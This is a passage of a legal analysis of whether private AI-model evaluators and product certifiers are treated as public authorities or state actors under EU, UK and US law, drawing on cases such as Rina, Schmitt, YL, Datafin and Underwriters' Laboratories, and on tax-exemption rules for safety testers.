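EU law has not always treated private testing as separate from the exercise of state power. In *van Schaik* (1994), the Court reasoned that authorising foreign garages to test Dutch cars would extend state authority beyond the country's borders, according to a summary on Lexploria. A recital to EU roadworthiness rules, reproduced by EU Monitor, calls testing "a sovereign activity", though one that private bodies may carry out under supervision. The two views are compatible if these sources are describing the state's responsibility for making sure that tests happen,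 because a state can have that responsibility without every tester exercising its power.

The leading case on certifiers is *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020). In February 2006 the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea, and more than 1,000 people died. The Rina companies had inspected the ship and issued its safety certificates on behalf of Panama, whose flag it sailed under. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the companies in Genoa, where they were based. Rina claimed the immunity that protects foreign states from being sued for their sovereign acts.

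Rina's argument was strong on its face, because safety treaties make the flag state responsible for certifying its ships, and the ship could not sail without the certificate. A comment on the website Conflict of Laws distinguishes Rina's private function of checking the ship against its own rules from its public function of issuing the certificates that the treaties require.

The Court asked whether Rina used powers "falling outside the scope of the ordinary legal rules" that apply between private individuals. Panama's delegation was not enough to show this, nor was the fact that Rina acted in Panama's interest and for the safety of passengers. The evidence suggested that Rina did not use such powers. It worked for a fee under a commercial contract with the shipowner, and Panama chose and interpreted the technical requirements. If Rina withdrew a certificate and the ship had to stay in port,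 the law imposed that penalty, not Rina. The Court left the final check of the facts to the judges in Genoa, but on this account Rina had no immunity and the case could proceed.

In *Rina*, the court decided only where the victims could sue, not whether Rina had been careless. Its reasoning still closely fits a notified body under the AI Act, which also works under contract, applies rules that others have written and triggers a ban that the law imposes. American courts may reach a different result, because the Supreme Court suggested in *Sullivan* that a private reviewer's binding decision could count as the state's.

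The Court's main test concerns special powers, and exercising judgement is not in itself a special power. Architects and doctors exercise a lot of judgement under ordinary contracts. This weakens one argument a provider could use to distinguish *Rina*, that AI certification leaves more to the certifier's judgement than inspecting ships or cars does. An inspector can measure the thickness of a hull against a fixed minimum, but the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and an "acceptable" level of remaining risk. Until standards exist, each notified body will have to decide what those words mean in practice.

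### When a private body counts as the state

A private certifier may have some of the state's obligations if it counts as an "emanation of the state". EU directives set goals that member states' laws must achieve. If a state fails to implement a directive properly, people can often rely on it directly against the state and its emanations, but not against other private parties.

Elaine Farrell's case tested how broadly that phrase applies. She was injured in Ireland in 1996 while sitting on the floor of a van that had no passenger seats. The driver was uninsured, so she claimed from the Motor Insurers' Bureau of Ireland, which the government and the insurance industry had set up by agreement, according to *Farrell v Whitty* (2017) in Lloyd's Insurance Law Reporter. The bureau refused to pay. Ireland had not properly implemented the directive that entitled her to compensation. By the time the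 main question reached the Court of Justice, she had received her money, and Courthouse News reports that the bureau and the Irish government were disputing which of them had to pay.

In *Elaine Farrell v Alan Whitty* (2017), the Court held that the bureau could be an emanation of the state even though it was private and not controlled by the state. It was enough that Ireland had given it a task in the public interest and special powers to carry it out. Irish law obliged every motor insurer to join the bureau, which could therefore make them all contribute. Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the Court, thought that special powers were not essential in every case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-413/15* (2017).

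A notified body has a public-interest task but probably lacks the special powers that would make it an emanation of the state. It can examine a provider's records only because the provider has applied for a certificate, and it cannot compel the provider's competitors to apply or pay. A state-owned laboratory would not need such powers, because state control is a separate ground for that status. The status matters less under the AI Act than it did in Farrell, because the Act is a regulation and binds private companies without national legislation. It could matter under other laws. For example, if a country failed to implement a directive on workers' rights, an assessor employed by a notified body could rely on the directive against that body only if it counted as an emanation of the state.

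### Germany's private holders of public power

German law uses the term *Beliehene*, roughly "entrusted persons", for private people and companies that a statute entrusts with exercising public power in their own name. Examples include aircraft captains, who may restrain dangerous passengers, and engineers who carry out compulsory vehicle inspections, even when they work for a private company such as TÜV Rheinland.

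The category largely determines who pays for mistakes. Suppose an engineer passes a car with defective brakes and the car injures a pedestrian. Under German law, the engineer was performing a public office, so Article 34 of the constitution makes the state that entrusted the engineer with the inspection liable to the pedestrian. The state can seek to recover the money from whoever was at fault only under certain conditions.

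This is consistent with the Portuguese case. "Official authority" there is an EU concept used to decide whether a country may restrict access to a market, and Germany can still call the same inspection public when deciding who must compensate a victim. The AI Act allows either approach, since it exempts a notified body from buying insurance where the state assumes its liability. But German courts have not generally treated notified bodies as *Beliehene*, so the same company can act for the state when it inspects a car and as a private business when it certifies a medical device.

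### The breast-implant case

The most important litigation over a notified body's mistakes concerns breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

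One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012 and sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008 the company had visited PIP's premises eight times, always with advance notice. It had examined the quality system but never the business records or the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the medical devices directive then in force did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also recognised that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but held that national law governs when a careless body must compensate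 them.

National courts have since reached different conclusions, so the same certifier could owe compensation in one country but not in another for its work with the same manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing had come to light that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In another implant case in 2020, the same court accepted that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and that breaching them can lead to liability in tort. In 2018, France's highest civil court set aside a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent.

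An AI provider could deceive a notified body as PIP did, by obtaining a certificate for one version of a system and then selling another. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a dishonest provider would conceal the change. After the PIP scandal, the EU required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires only periodic audits, though the notified body may run further tests during them. A court might also apply the duty to investigate warning signs, established in *Schmitt*, to notified bodies for AI. A credible public report that a certified system misidentifies people could then oblige the notified body to examine the system again.

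### Who evaluates general-purpose models

The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, and the Act does not expressly require the provider to use an outside evaluator.

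The Commission's AI Office can check the results. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to establish compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. It can demand access to the model through a technical interface or to its source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission may have independent experts do the evaluation on its behalf, including members of the scientific panel that Article 68 creates. The panel's members also advise the AI Office on methods and alert it to possible systemic risks.

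An expert's findings have no legal force of their own. The Commission decides whether the provider has broken the law, and the provider can challenge that decision in the EU courts. The EU's 2026 amendments similarly limit the role of outside experts for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The AI Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, but only its own officials may enter premises, copy records and question staff.

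Private evaluators get most of their work from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help providers comply with the AI Act, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent external evaluators test them too. They may skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

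After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models. Signatories may not retaliate against those evaluators for publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' data. They normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. On paper, these rules protect an evaluator's right to publish better than some of the contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their embedded evaluators.

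The Code does not make those evaluators agents of the Commission. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A provider can rely on the Code to show how it complies, but following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The provider also chooses the evaluator and negotiates the contract, so the evaluation remains private work even when the AI Office receives the report.

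### When a notified body acts for the Commission

The Omnibus blurs this division in one area. The AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, and those that form part of very large online platforms. Some of these systems, such as a facial recognition product built on the developer's own model, may be high-risk and need an outside assessment. In that case, the provider applies to the Commission, which must pass the work to a notified body that "shall act on behalf of the Commission". The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly.

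*Rina* suggests that these words alone would not give the notified body public powers, because Rina too had acted on a state's behalf. But the Commission is legally responsible for these assessments, so a provider refused a certificate would have a good argument that the refusal was the Commission's own act and could be challenged in the EU courts. The Act does not settle whether the provider could bring that challenge directly or would first have to use the appeal procedure for notified bodies.

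*Meroni v High Authority* (1958) limits the powers that the Commission may delegate to private bodies. An Italian steelmaker challenged a levy that rested on decisions by two private bodies running a scheme for scrap metal. The Court annulled the levy decision, holding that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under its own supervision, and not wide discretion. The ruling is the nearest EU equivalent of the American private nondelegation doctrine. Delegation to a notified body should satisfy *Meroni* if the body checks AI systems against detailed standards, but it would be harder to defend if the body had to decide for itself how much risk society should accept.

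| Evaluation | Whose act it is in law |
|---|---|
| A provider assesses its own high-risk system | The provider's |
| A notified body assesses a system for a provider | The notified body's, as a private business in EU law |
| A market surveillance authority assesses a biometric system for the police | The public authority's |
| A notified body assesses a system that the AI Office supervises | Probably the Commission's, but no court has ruled |
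| An expert evaluates a general-purpose model under Article 92 | The Commission's |
| An external evaluator tests a model under the Code of Practice | The evaluator's, under a private contract |

One organisation could appear in several rows, but moving between them may be difficult. Experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one under investigation. METR uses developers' models for free and has staff inside two of the developers, so the Commission would have to decide whether it is independent enough. If METR is not, the Commission could be unable to appoint the evaluators who know the leading models best.

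## When is a private evaluator a public authority in UK law?

The UK has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so an evaluator's legal status there depends on general public law. That law determines whether the evaluator must respect human rights, whether a court can review its decisions, and whether it must answer the public's requests for information. Each question has its own test, and a body can meet one test but not another. The AI Security Institute meets all three because it is part of a government department, while an evaluator hired by a developer almost certainly meets none. A company that tests models for the institute under contract is harder to classify, but it is probably closer to the hired evaluator than to the institute.

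### Human rights duties

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to violate rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as privacy, free expression and a fair hearing. Companies can rely on some Convention rights, including the protection of property, so both users and developers could sue.

Government departments, councils and the police are "core" public authorities, and the duty covers everything they do. The Act also covers "any person certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature". These are "functional" public authorities, and the duty does not cover their private acts. For example, a company that runs a prison must respect the prisoners' rights, but buying their food is a private act.

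Core public authorities cannot claim Convention rights, but functional public authorities can. An evaluator classed as a functional public authority could therefore still invoke freedom of expression to defend a critical report.

The Act does not define a public function. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set out the main factors for identifying one in *Aston Cantlow v Wallbank* (2003). A parish church council had demanded that a couple who owned former church land pay almost £100,000 to repair the part of the church around the altar, according to the British Institute of Human Rights guide *Hybrid public bodies*. The couple argued that the demand violated their right to property.

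Lord Nicholls thought no single test could cover every case. He suggested considering how far public money pays for the function, whether the body uses statutory powers, whether it takes the place of central or local government, and whether it provides a public service. The couple lost because the court treated the repair bill as a private debt. The church council had served its notice under a 1932 Act of Parliament (Law Gazette, *Lay rector's obligation to repair chancel of parish church*), so a statutory power does not always make a function public.

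The same court divided three to two over a private care home in *YL v Birmingham City Council and others* (2007). The council had arranged for a woman known as YL to live in a home run by Southern Cross, a commercial company, and paid most of the fees. In June 2006 the company gave her family 28 days' notice to end her stay. She claimed that this violated her right to respect for her home, but her claim could succeed only if caring for her was a public function.

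Lord Bingham and Lady Hale thought the care home was performing a public function. For about 60 years the state had accepted final responsibility for housing and caring for people who could not arrange this themselves. It regulated the homes in detail, made many breaches criminal offences and paid when residents could not. Lord Bingham believed that Parliament had written the Human Rights Act with this kind of outsourcing in mind.

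The majority disagreed. Lord Scott pointed out that Southern Cross charged commercial fees, received no subsidy, could turn residents away and had no special powers over them. He thought that if every contractor acquired the council's duties, even lifeguards at a municipal swimming pool might become public authorities. Lord Mance considered the source of a contractor's role important. He contrasted a firm that enforces traffic law on a public road for a council with the same firm enforcing parking rules on private land. He also gave little weight to regulation, because the state closely regulates many private businesses.

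Lord Neuberger's example is the most useful for AI testing. He reasoned that when the Ministry of Defence orders military equipment from a private manufacturer, the ministry performs a public function by placing the order, but the manufacturer does not perform one by filling it. A company that tests models for the AI Security Institute could argue that it, too, only supplies what the government has ordered. If the institute wanted the company to have human rights duties, it could reply that judging a threat to national security is closer to the core of government than making equipment. The institute's argument would be stronger if the company decided which models were too dangerous, rather than running tests the institute had designed.

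Parliament has since reversed the result for care homes without changing the general test. Under a 2008 law, private homes performed a public function when they provided care under contract with a local authority, though Disability Rights UK notes that the law did not cover residents who paid privately. Section 73 of the Care Act 2014 now brings most registered care providers under the Human Rights Act when a public authority arranges or pays for the care. Parliament could pass a similar provision for AI evaluators.

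In 2009 the Court of Appeal took a broader view of public functions than the majority in *YL*. London and Quadrant, a housing association, had started to evict a social tenant, Ms Weaver, and conceded that some of its functions were public. According to the Legal Action Group's *R (Weaver) v London and Quadrant Housing Trust*, the court therefore had to decide only whether ending a social tenancy was a private act. The court held by two to one that ending the tenancy was not a private act, even though the association was using an ordinary tenancy agreement. The ruling did not extend to tenants who paid a market rent.

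London and Quadrant's public subsidy and close work with councils on allocating homes counted towards treating the housing association as a public authority. A nonprofit evaluator that relied on government grants and helped ministers set priorities would resemble London and Quadrant more closely than a laboratory that charged a fee for each test would.

### Judicial review of private power

In a judicial review, a court can set aside a decision that is unlawful, irrational or unfair, but it does not decide the matter afresh. Until the 1980s, lawyers could plausibly argue that judicial review applied only to bodies whose power came from statute or the Crown. The Court of Appeal rejected that limit in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987).

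Datafin and Norton Opax were competing to buy a company called McCorquodale. The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, a private body, wrote and enforced the City of London's code for takeover bids. Datafin complained that Norton Opax had secretly worked with an investor who bought shares at a price above the final offers. The investor would earn about £350,000 in fees if Norton Opax won and £35,000 if it lost. The panel found no agreement between Norton Opax and the investor, and Datafin asked the court to review that decision.

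The panel had no statutory powers or formal constitution, and it argued that its authority came entirely from its members' consent. But the court found that considerable public power supported it. The Governor of the Bank of England appointed its chairman and deputy chairman. The Stock Exchange could punish members who broke the code and could withhold a listing, which was a statutory function. The government had also left detailed takeover rules out of its own regulations because it preferred to rely on the panel's code. The code applied to anyone making a takeover bid, including companies that had never agreed to it.

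The judges held that they could review the panel, but found no reason to overturn its decision. Sir John Donaldson expected that courts would normally let the panel's decisions stand during a bid and correct any legal errors afterwards, so that bidders could not use lawsuits to delay their rivals. A court might show the same restraint if a developer challenged an evaluation days before releasing a model.

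Judicial review does not usually cover bodies whose power comes only from agreement. In *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* (1993), the Court of Appeal declined to review the private club that then regulated British horse racing. The club had disqualified the Aga Khan's filly from a major race after she failed a drug test. Its power over him was contractual, even though he had little choice but to accept its rules if he wanted to race in Britain. The government had also not made the club part of a system of regulation. He could still have sued for breach of contract.

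The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be closer to the Jockey Club than to the takeover panel, as long as it relied on contracts with its members. *Datafin* would become a better guide if British ministers relied on the body's code instead of writing their own rules, and a public agency penalised companies that broke the code.

The closest British case to a developer hiring an evaluator is *Holmcroft Properties v KPMG* (2018). Barclays had mis-sold products meant to protect businesses against changes in interest rates. It agreed with the financial regulator to compensate customers and, with the regulator's approval, appointed the accounting firm KPMG to check that each offer was fair. Barclays offered one customer, Holmcroft, compensation for only part of its claimed losses. KPMG approved the offer, and Holmcroft argued that KPMG had treated it unfairly.

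The first court refused to review KPMG, partly because the regulator could not have imposed the compensation scheme on Barclays, according to RPC's *Relief for Skilled Persons*. The Court of Appeal upheld the result but thought the lower court had focused too narrowly on where KPMG's power came from, as Melanie Carter explains in the Law Gazette. Even with the wider regulatory background taken into account, the court found that KPMG's decision was not public enough for judicial review. The main reason, according to a passage quoted in TLT's *The end of redress scheme outcome challenges*, was that Holmcroft was really pursuing a private claim for money, and the regulator's involvement did not change that.

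A developer could therefore hire an evaluator with the AI Security Institute's approval without making the evaluator subject to judicial review. But *Holmcroft* might carry less weight if the evaluator had to decide whether a model threatened the public, because that decision would not involve a private claim for compensation.

A private company can also be a public authority when it takes over a public body's work. Hampshire's county council had run farmers' markets under statutory powers, then set up a nonprofit company to run them. A trout farmer challenged one of the company's decisions in *Hampshire County Council v Graham Beer t/a Hammer Trout Farm* (2003). The Court of Appeal held that the company was subject to judicial review and was a public authority under the Human Rights Act. In *YL*, Lord Mance attributed the result partly to the public's traditional right of access to such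 markets. If the government turned the AI Security Institute into a nonprofit company that carried on the same work, anyone challenging the new company in court would rely heavily on this case.

Lord Justice Dyson's test in that case was whether a decision had "a sufficient public element, flavour or character". Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* notes that he accepted critics could call this question-begging. Until a court has ruled on an evaluator, the test gives evaluators little certainty about whether they are public authorities.

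### Requests for information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies mainly to bodies on a list, such as government departments. It also covers companies wholly owned by public authorities. Anyone can ask a covered body for information it holds, subject to exemptions for matters such as national security and commercial secrets. A private evaluator that is not on the list has no duty to answer requests, even if a court has held that it performs a public function under the Human Rights Act.

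Section 5 lets ministers add private bodies by order, after consulting them. Ministers can add a body if it appears to exercise functions of a public nature, or if it provides a service under contract with a public authority that itself has the function of providing that service. They used the first ground in 2011 for the Financial Ombudsman Service and UCAS, which handles university applications, and in 2015 for Network Rail.

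In *YL*, Lord Mance reasoned that Parliament would hardly have needed the second ground if every contractor providing a public authority's services were already performing a public function. Ministers could therefore bring one of the AI Security Institute's contractors under freedom of information law without giving it human rights duties. They would have more difficulty designating an evaluator that worked only for developers, because it would have no public contract and its function would probably be private.

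The Act also treats information that a private contractor holds on a public authority's behalf as the authority's own. A journalist could therefore ask the institute's department for the raw results of tests that a company had run for the institute, although an exemption might apply. The Act would not normally cover the company's internal emails about its staff.

### The three tests applied to AI evaluators

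| Body | Human rights duties | Judicial review | Information requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Yes, in everything it does | Yes, for its public decisions | Yes, through its department |
| Company testing models for the institute | Probably not | Probably not | Only through the department, for information held on its behalf |
| Evaluator hired by a developer | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No |

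The institute has no power to demand access to models, but this makes little difference to its own status. A court could still review an official report that was unfair to a developer, though it would probably hesitate to question a technical finding. A supplier that loses an order to sell the institute computers, however, usually cannot get a judicial review without showing some public element beyond the contract. The institute must still respect human rights when it makes ordinary purchases like this, because it is part of a core public authority.

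When a contractor runs the test, the most likely defendant is the institute. If officials relied on a company's flawed test to warn the public about a model, the developer could challenge their decision to issue the warning. The developer would then have a remedy without a court having to treat the company as a public authority. This is less help to a person whose private conversations the company mishandled during the test. In *YL*, the majority was partly reassured that the council still had human rights duties and could impose terms on the care home. The institute could likewise write privacy duties into its contracts, and data protection law applies to the company regardless.

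### If Parliament made evaluation compulsory

A duty to hire an evaluator would probably not by itself make that evaluator a public authority if developers could choose among competing firms and the evaluator only gave an opinion. British companies have long had to hire private auditors for their accounts. Fountain Court, the chambers of the regulator's barrister in *Holmcroft*, points out that KPMG worked for Barclays under a statute on expert reviews of financial firms, but the courts still treated KPMG's decision as private. One of the first court's reasons was that the scheme was voluntary. Compulsion would remove that reason but not the others.

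The position would change if a developer could not release a model without the evaluator's approval. In *Datafin*, Lord Justice Lloyd thought a body with statutory power was clearly subject to judicial review. The evaluator would probably have human rights duties too, because its refusal could affect the developer's property and business. Courts have found compulsion important in another setting, holding that a private nursing home was performing a public function when it detained a mental patient under a statute. In *YL*, Lord Mance agreed with that decision. The evaluator could argue, as the ship inspectors did in *Rina*, that Parliament had imposed the ban and the evaluator had only reported a technical result. No British court has had to choose between these arguments for an AI evaluator.

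Parliament could also give a minister the power to approve models and let private firms exercise it. Under the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994, a minister can authorise a company to perform certain statutory functions, and the law then generally treats the company's acts as the minister's own. Lord Mance considered this a clear case of a private body with public functions. The 1994 Act excludes powers of entry, search and seizure, so Parliament would have to legislate separately to let a private evaluator enter a developer's offices without consent.

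None of these changes would automatically bring the evaluator under the Freedom of Information Act. Parliament would have to add it to the Act's list of public authorities, or ministers would have to designate it.

The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, took a voluntary approach to "AI assurance", its term for work such as testing and auditing AI systems. The government planned a group of experts and industry bodies to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. A firm that signed such a code would gain no power over developers, so signing would not by itself make the firm a public authority under any of the three tests.

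## What must a body do to count as serving a public purpose?

METR is a nonprofit and Apollo Research is a company with a public mission, but neither is part of any government. Private bodies that serve a public purpose can receive a tax exemption, a special corporate form or access to public money. In return they accept duties, such as keeping their assets for the stated purpose, but not the duties of a public body. In *Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School Association* (2024), former pupils argued that a private school's tax exemption counted as federal funding, which would have subjected the school to a federal ban on sex discrimination. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, rejected the argument.

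### How product testing became tax-exempt

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts organisations from income tax if they pursue certain purposes, including charity, science and education. Congress added "testing for public safety" to the list in 1954, after Underwriters Laboratories, the electrical safety tester, lost a tax case.

In *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Minton, 1943), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, concluded that a product-testing laboratory mainly served insurers and manufacturers and that any benefit to the public was incidental. Fire insurers controlled the laboratory, and 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of insurance companies. Nearly all its income came from manufacturers, who paid well above cost to have their products tested. The laboratory put its label on products that passed but did not disclose which ones failed.

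The lower tax tribunal had also ruled against the laboratory, in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*. Murdock dissented, because he thought the laboratory's "broad, general public service" was charitable. In 1954 Congress in effect adopted his view. The Senate committee wanted to cover organisations that test whether consumer products, such as electrical goods, are fit for public use. The laboratory's nonprofit successors later moved the testing business into a company, UL Solutions, which sold shares to the public in 2024.

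### Testing for the public or for the manufacturer

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has interpreted the 1954 phrase narrowly. *Rev. Rul. 65-61* (1965) exempted a nonprofit that tested stoves, fuel tanks and other equipment for pleasure boats. Boat and engine manufacturers and marine insurers provided most of the nonprofit's money, which did not disqualify it. But it charged manufacturers no more than its costs, published its standards and worked with the Coast Guard.

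Three years later, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968) refused an exemption to a nonprofit that ran clinical trials for drug companies. The companies chose the drugs, paid for everything and used the results to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Although medical journals were free to publish the results, the IRS reasoned that an unapproved drug is not yet a consumer product and that the trials were a service to the manufacturer. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201701022* (2017) applied the same reasoning to company-sponsored trials.

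The IRS also denied tax exemption to a nonprofit that certified cargo containers (*Rev. Rul. 78-426*, 1978). Shippers could use uncertified containers, but foreign ports might delay them or turn them away, so certification mainly helped businesses to trade. The safety standards protected dockworkers and other people who handled containers, not the general public.

A chatbot with millions of users is easier to call a consumer product than a cargo container is. An evaluator that tests it after release and publishes a safety rating would resemble the boat tester. Testing an unreleased model seems more like a drug trial, especially if the developer needs the result to satisfy a regulator. Compulsory evaluation could therefore make this exemption harder to get. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are a service that developers must buy, as drug trials are. The IRS does not appear to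 have published a ruling on an AI evaluator.

### Why donors get no deduction

Donors can deduct gifts to most 501(c)(3) organisations from taxable income, but not gifts to a body that only tests for public safety. Congress added safety testing to the list of exempt purposes in 1954 but not to the separate list, in section 170(c), of purposes for which gifts are deductible. The IRS cited this omission in the boat ruling but gave no policy reason for it. Congress may have left safety testing out because product testers were funded by fees, which manufacturers could already deduct as a business expense.

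The Code of Federal Regulations excludes safety testers from the definition of "private foundation", so they avoid the special taxes and restrictions that apply to charities with only a few donors.

An evaluator that depends on donations has good reason to claim a scientific or educational purpose instead. To qualify as scientific, it must do research in the public interest, and the regulations exclude ordinary product testing done as part of commercial operations. An evaluator that invents a way to detect deception in models and publishes the method therefore has a strong claim, while one that runs the same standard test for each client has a weaker one, however skilled its staff.

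### Relieving the government of a burden

A body can also be charitable because it lessens the burdens of government. The IRS set out two conditions in Revenue Ruling 85-2, which concerned a group that helped the volunteers who represent neglected children in court. The government must regard the activity as its own burden, and the group must actually reduce that burden. A group does not meet these conditions just because governments sometimes do such work or because an official praises the group for doing it.

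The closest case to AI evaluation is *Indiana Crop Improvement Association v. Commissioner* (1981), in which Purdue, a state university, had delegated the official certification of crop seed to a private association. The IRS objected that the association served commercial seed growers, but the Tax Court upheld its tax exemption, partly because it did a job the state treated as its own. The IRS has also exempted private doctors' organisations that federal law created to review treatment paid for by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

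California's designation of an evaluator probably doesn't show that the evaluator relieves the state of a burden. Under SB 813 the state will recognise that an evaluator is competent, but it has not accepted testing models as its own responsibility. The Illinois law puts the duty on developers, so an auditor there relieves developers of a burden rather than the state. A nonprofit that ran tests for CAISI would have a better argument, because testing models is part of CAISI's job.

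Congress could strengthen a nonprofit's claim to serve a public purpose by making model testing a federal task and assigning it to that nonprofit by name. But if the nonprofit also had exclusive powers, a court might treat it as governmental, as the Tenth Circuit treated the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in *Ackerman*.

### An evaluator whose clients can veto publication

Suppose a nonprofit gets 60 per cent of its income from the developers it tests and the rest from donations, and its contracts let each developer veto publication of the results.

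The exemption would depend on whom the paid work benefits, not on the 60 per cent alone. The tax code sets no fixed limit on fees from an activity that serves the exempt purpose, and the boat tester expected to support itself through fees eventually. In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a group that gave consumer information to anyone free of charge but also served its business members. The Court held that a single non-exempt purpose, if substantial, destroys the exemption. Work that brings in most of a nonprofit's income will usually be substantial.

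Letting a developer veto publication is much more dangerous, because the developer could advertise good results and hide bad ones, much as Underwriters Laboratories kept quiet about failures. A veto would also weaken the evaluator's claim to be doing scientific research. Under Revenue Ruling 76-296, research that a company pays for can be in the public interest if the results are published promptly, but not if the sponsor withholds them for longer than it needs to secure its patents or other ownership rights.

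| Feature | Effect on the exemption | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can veto publication | Endangers it | Underwriters Laboratories' silence about failed products |
| Developers supply 60 per cent of income | Depends on the work they pay for | The boat tester, which planned to live on fees |
| Fees are well above cost | Endangers it | Underwriters Laboratories' profits |
| The evaluator tests models the public already uses | Helps | The 1954 amendment on consumer products |
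| The developer needs the test to meet a legal requirement | Endangers it | The drug tester |
| The evaluator publishes its results free | Helps, but may not be enough | The drug tester, whose results were open to journals |

On these facts the evaluator would probably lose a dispute with the IRS if the contract tests were its main activity. If they were a smaller part of its work, it might keep the exemption and pay tax on the contract income. UC Davis' *Clinical Trial/Drug Test Agreements* describes how universities, which are exempt because they teach and do research, can owe tax on drug testing done solely to meet federal requirements. By contrast, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 54-73* (1954) excluded income from research for the government from the tax on unrelated business.

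The evaluator could largely repair its position by replacing the veto with a right to redact trade secrets and security details by a short deadline. It could also limit its income from developers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 per cent of its annual total, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. Such a cap mainly protects the evaluator's independence, but it also makes it harder for the IRS to argue that the evaluator exists to serve developers.

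### Public benefit in UK charity law

In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 requires a charity to have only charitable purposes, such as advancing education, advancing science or saving lives, and to pursue them for the public benefit. The benefit must reach the public or a large enough section of it, and any private benefit must be incidental.

A body can be a charity even if it charges fees to the people it oversees. The General Medical Council, which registers and disciplines British doctors, gets most of its income from their fees. A court refused it charitable status in 1928, but the Charity Commission registered it as a charity in 2001 because it protects patients.

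A veto over publication would be as serious a problem for a British charity as for an American one. In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), a case about a trust set up by Amnesty International, the judge said that research is normally charitable only if it produces useful knowledge and the researchers intend to share it. He held that the trust was not charitable because some of its purposes were political, such as changing foreign laws. A British evaluator could campaign for AI legislation to support its charitable work, but a body that existed to change the law would not be a charity.

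In Britain, a gift to a safety tester that qualified as a charity would get the usual tax relief, because charity law there has no equivalent of the American gap for donors. The Charity Commission can investigate a charity that strays from its purposes and, in serious cases, remove its trustees.

### Delaware's public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. It can pay dividends, it owes ordinary income tax, and donors cannot deduct gifts to it. Confusingly, New York uses the same name for state authorities such as the one that runs its subway.

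Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, so directors have wide discretion. The company must report to its shareholders on its progress every two years, but the statute does not require it to publish the report.

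Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the company. If its shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. Customers, employees and the people the company promised to benefit have only the claims they would have against any other company, such as for injury or breach of contract.

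The charter mainly protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit. A board that delayed a dangerous model could cite the charter to defend the delay to shareholders. But if the board released the model early, the public could not use the charter against it.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

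Anthropic's trust gives people other than investors real power over who runs the company. But the trust exists for a purpose, and no member of the public is a beneficiary who could sue the trustees. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough holdings could enforce the trust, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the trustees' judgement and the shareholders' restraint.

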